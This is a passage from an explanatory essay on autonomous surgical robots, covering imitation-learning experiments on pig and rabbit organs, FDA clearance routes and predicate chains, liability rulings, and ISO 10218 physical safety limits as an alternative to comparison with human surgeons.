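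The system has two neural networks, both trained by imitation. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment, one network processes recent camera images every three seconds and produces an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip or to move the right arm to the right. The other turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. The training data contain more than 18,000 demonstrations on organs from 34 pigs, about 20 hours in total (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, *ImitateCholec*, 2026). Some demonstrations start with an instrument in the wrong place, to teach the robot to recover from mistakes.

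The robot learned from demonstrations that differed somewhat from surgical custom. A surgical resident had trained the two demonstrators, who were research assistants without clinical roles. To reuse each organ, they mostly used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. The researchers then added the closing movement to the recordings by computer, so the robot learned mainly from cuts that nobody had completed. The researchers also left out about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, where a surgeon would probably need the most care.

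Eight successes are also weak evidence of reliability. If each of the 17 steps independently succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would fail about one operation in six but would still have a one-in-four chance of completing eight in a row.

The researchers compared the robot with only one surgeon. The robot moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance, but took nearly 41% longer. Axel Krieger, who led the work, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that they ran it slowly so they could intervene. The researchers did not test how the robot would handle bleeding or tissue that moves as the patient breathes. People reloaded the clips and changed the tools, and the duct and artery were already exposed when the robot began.

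### From pig organs to living animals

Earlier robots had also operated on living animals, but they relied less on machine learning. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that stitched bowel in living pigs. The robot generated surgical plans, and the operator chose among them. It stitched bowel outside the body more consistently and accurately than expert surgeons did.

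*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot, trained by imitation, that removed the appendix from living rabbits. The researchers attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. They then tested the robot on four others, with a surgeon telling it when to move from one phase to the next. It succeeded in three. In the fourth, a safety control stopped an arm before the learned software could act, and the operation was finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

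Yee and colleagues also found that closer imitation was not always safer. In a simulator, they tested several versions of the system, letting progressively more of its image-processing network adapt to the demonstrations. The average difference between the system's movements and the surgeons' fell from 0.152 to 0.142 on their scale, but the share of trials in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point in the body rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 trials, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. A maker therefore can't prove that a robot is safe just by showing that its movements closely match a surgeon's.

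Other robots have taken over a surgical assistant's work. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a robot controlled the camera throughout kidney removals in living pigs while surgeons operated. The robot in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) holds the bowel taut for the surgeon. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on an artificial abdomen and 12 of 15 on pig bowel, but the researchers report only preliminary runs in living pigs. Surgeons controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from pigs in July 2026, so those robots were not autonomous (*World First*, Cockerill, 2026).

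Reinforcement learning has made less progress in surgery than in driving. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation performed three assistive tasks on a living animal: holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing clips. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies of learning robots and found no report of one trained this way operating autonomously on a living person. Seven studies tested the same system in simulation and in reality. Success rates in reality ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower, so a new technique that works in simulation may fail on real tissue.

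Surgical robots on the American market have little autonomy. Shahid and colleagues cite a survey of 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. On an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, 86% were at level 1, where the robot only assists. Three reached level 3, where the robot can propose a plan and carry it out once a person has approved it.

### Three routes to the American market

A company with a moderate-risk device usually files a 510(k) notification. It chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and tries to show that its own device is substantially equivalent. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, reached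 the market this way in 2000.

If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request. The FDA then judges the device on its own evidence and sets special controls, such as particular tests or training for users. If the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. In 2017 the FDA used this route for AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. Shahid and colleagues call it the first cleared robot to remove tissue autonomously, though it follows a plan that the surgeon sets.

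High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the company to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually through clinical trials. The company does not need a predicate device, but a trial of a surgical robot would probably compare its patients with patients of human surgeons, making ordinary surgical practice the basis for comparison.

Whichever route a device takes, a significant change normally requires a new submission. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a company can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*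 (2025).

The statute that authorizes these plans requires a robot cleared through a 510(k) to remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after every planned change. A version changed under a plan cannot serve as a predicate, so competitors can compare their devices only with the version that the FDA originally reviewed.

### One robot, two versions

Suppose a company builds a robot that clips and cuts as surgeons do, with a surgeon watching who can stop it. A year later, reinforcement learning in a simulator finds that cutting the duct from behind, at an angle no surgeon uses, causes fewer leaks of bile. The company wants to add this cut through an update. These are the likely results:

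| Route | First version, which copies surgeons | Update with the new cut |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Probably refused | Possible, with the first version as predicate |
| De Novo | Possible, if the FDA considers the risk moderate | Possible, if the cut raises a new question but the risk stays moderate |
| Premarket approval | Necessary, if the FDA considers the risk high | A supplement to the approval, probably with data from patients |
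| Change control plan | Can accompany any of these routes | Covers the cut only if the plan described it |

The first version would have trouble getting 510(k) clearance even though it does nothing unusual. Its most obvious predicate is a robot that a surgeon controls, for which the safety question was whether the arm follows the surgeon's hand. The FDA would probably consider it a different question whether the new robot's software can tell the bile duct from another tube. The level 3 robots would not help either, because they do different jobs, such as shaping bone or harvesting hair follicles. A surgeon sued over the same cut could cite medical custom, but what surgeons do cannot serve as a predicate because a predicate must be a device.

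The De Novo route would depend on how much the FDA trusted the supervising surgeon to step in. Cutting the wrong duct can cause lasting liver damage, and a surgeon who has watched a hundred perfect operations may react too slowly when the next one goes wrong. The FDA could require tests on unusual anatomy and limit how long the robot may take to stop. If it decided that such controls were not enough, the company would need premarket approval.

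A change control plan would suit routine improvements to this robot. The company could promise to retrain it on more operations and to release the result only if, say, 99% of clips landed within a millimetre of the right place. But the company could not have described a cut that nobody had thought of. It might instead ask permission to make any change that kept the robot's actions within a fixed KL divergence of human surgeons' actions. But the FDA could not predict from that number where the blade would go, and a cut that the robot seldom makes could still be fatal.

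The company would therefore need a new submission, but it could use its own first version as the predicate, since both versions have the same purpose and depend on the software putting the cut in the right place. If the FDA accepted the comparison, good test results might be enough, and the cut that no surgeon makes would get through review more easily than the ordinary cut had. The FDA would have reason to reject the comparison if the blade had to pass behind the duct, out of the camera's view, because the first version did not have that danger.

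The approval route also affects whether an injured patient can sue. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared through a 510(k), partly because that review had examined equivalence rather than safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred most state-law claims over the design of devices with premarket approval, the stricter route. A patient hurt by an unusual cut might therefore have no claim if the robot had premarket approval, while a patient hurt by a customary cut could sue the maker of a robot with a 510(k). For companies that can afford premarket approval, this protection from lawsuits offsets some of the burden on innovators that Parchomovsky and Stein describe.

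### Do weak predecessors set the bar?

Critics object that a 510(k) compares a new device with an older one without establishing that the older one was safe and effective. Many chains of predicates lead back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress gave the FDA its present powers over them. In 2010 the company DePuy recalled a metal-on-metal hip implant after about one in eight had needed replacement within five years. The implant had reached the American market without a clinical trial. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its chain of predicates through 95 earlier devices, including metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, had recommended in 2011 that the FDA replace the 510(k) process.

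Small declines in safety can also add up along a chain of predicates. Suppose the first robot causes serious complications in 1.0% of patients, and each new model's rate is 10% higher than the last, a difference too small for its tests to detect. Every model is roughly equivalent to its predicate, but the rate reaches 1.6% after five generations and 2.6% after ten.

The argument for approval by equivalence is that most improvements are small, and requiring a trial for each would prevent many of them. Suppose a better clip for gallbladder surgery reduces complications from 1.0% to 0.9%. Showing this by the usual statistical standards would take nearly 150,000 patients in each of two groups, and no company would run such a trial for a clip. Yet Hansen and colleagues report that surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so the better clip could spare about 750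 people a complication annually. The 510(k) process lets the company sell the clip after laboratory tests.

The same arithmetic supports the critics, because a trial too small to detect a 10% improvement will also miss a 10% decline. The defence is therefore convincing only if someone keeps counting complications after the device goes on sale. This is easier with robots than it was with hip implants, because robots can record every movement. If robots performed a fifth of American gallbladder operations, they would treat 150,000 patients a year, though hospitals would have to report those patients' outcomes.

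The choice of predicate also matters. Equivalence is a reasonable test for a modest change to a robot that has performed well in many patients, but a poor one for the tenth robot in a chain if the first was never properly tested, however closely each resembles the one before. In 2023 the FDA proposed guidance that would encourage companies to pick predicates with good safety records, but guidance is not binding.

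### Physical limits instead of a comparator

A safety rule can set requirements for a machine without comparing it with a person or an older machine, as the rules for factory robots do. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot and its installation in a workplace. The standard requires safety functions, such as emergency stops and monitored speed limits, and specifies how reliable they must be.

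If people share a robot's workspace without a fence, one option is to keep them far enough away that the robot can always stop in time. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to detect an approaching worker and then brakes steadily to a halt in 0.3 seconds. The usual assumption is that a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the worker covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm moves 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres during it. The robot must therefore start to react when the worker is at least 0.89 metres away, plus a margin for measurement error.

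Another option is to allow contact but limit its force. A 2016 specification, which the new edition incorporates, allows a robot to clamp a person's hand with at most 140 newtons of force, about the weight of 14 kg. Its pressure limits draw on experiments that measured when volunteers began to feel pain. The standard depends on how much the human body can tolerate, not on how human workers behave. A robot that learns an unusual way to lift a box needs no special justification if its speed, force and distance from people stay within the limits.

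Safety limits work when injury depends mainly on quantities engineers can measure, when stopping is safe, and when the employer controls the surroundings. The buyer must also be able to judge separately whether the robot does its job well, because a robot that never moves meets every limit. In the simulations by Yee and colleagues, one large general-purpose model seldom strayed from the entry point, but no version of it ever closed an instrument on the tissue.

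Surgery meets few of these conditions, and ISO 10218 does not cover medical robots. A robot with enough force to cut the right duct can also cut the wrong one, and stopping halfway through a cut may leave the patient bleeding. Physical limits still add protection. The rabbit robot would abort if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point, and under the learned policy the deviation never exceeded 0.84 mm. It also had to pass five checks before cutting with electric current, including that the instrument's jaws had closed. Both rules can be applied without comparing the robot to a surgeon or a predicate device, but they cannot establish that the tissue between the jaws is the appendix.

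Cars pose a different problem because they must pass close to people at speeds that could kill them. Regulators can't set a harmless speed for a main road, which is one reason they compare driverless cars with a competent and careful human driver. A delivery robot on a pavement is closer to the factory case, since it is light and can usually stop safely. A requirement to slow down near pedestrians would have prohibited the robot from squeezing past the pedestrian who broke a hip, without regulators having to decide what a careful courier would do.
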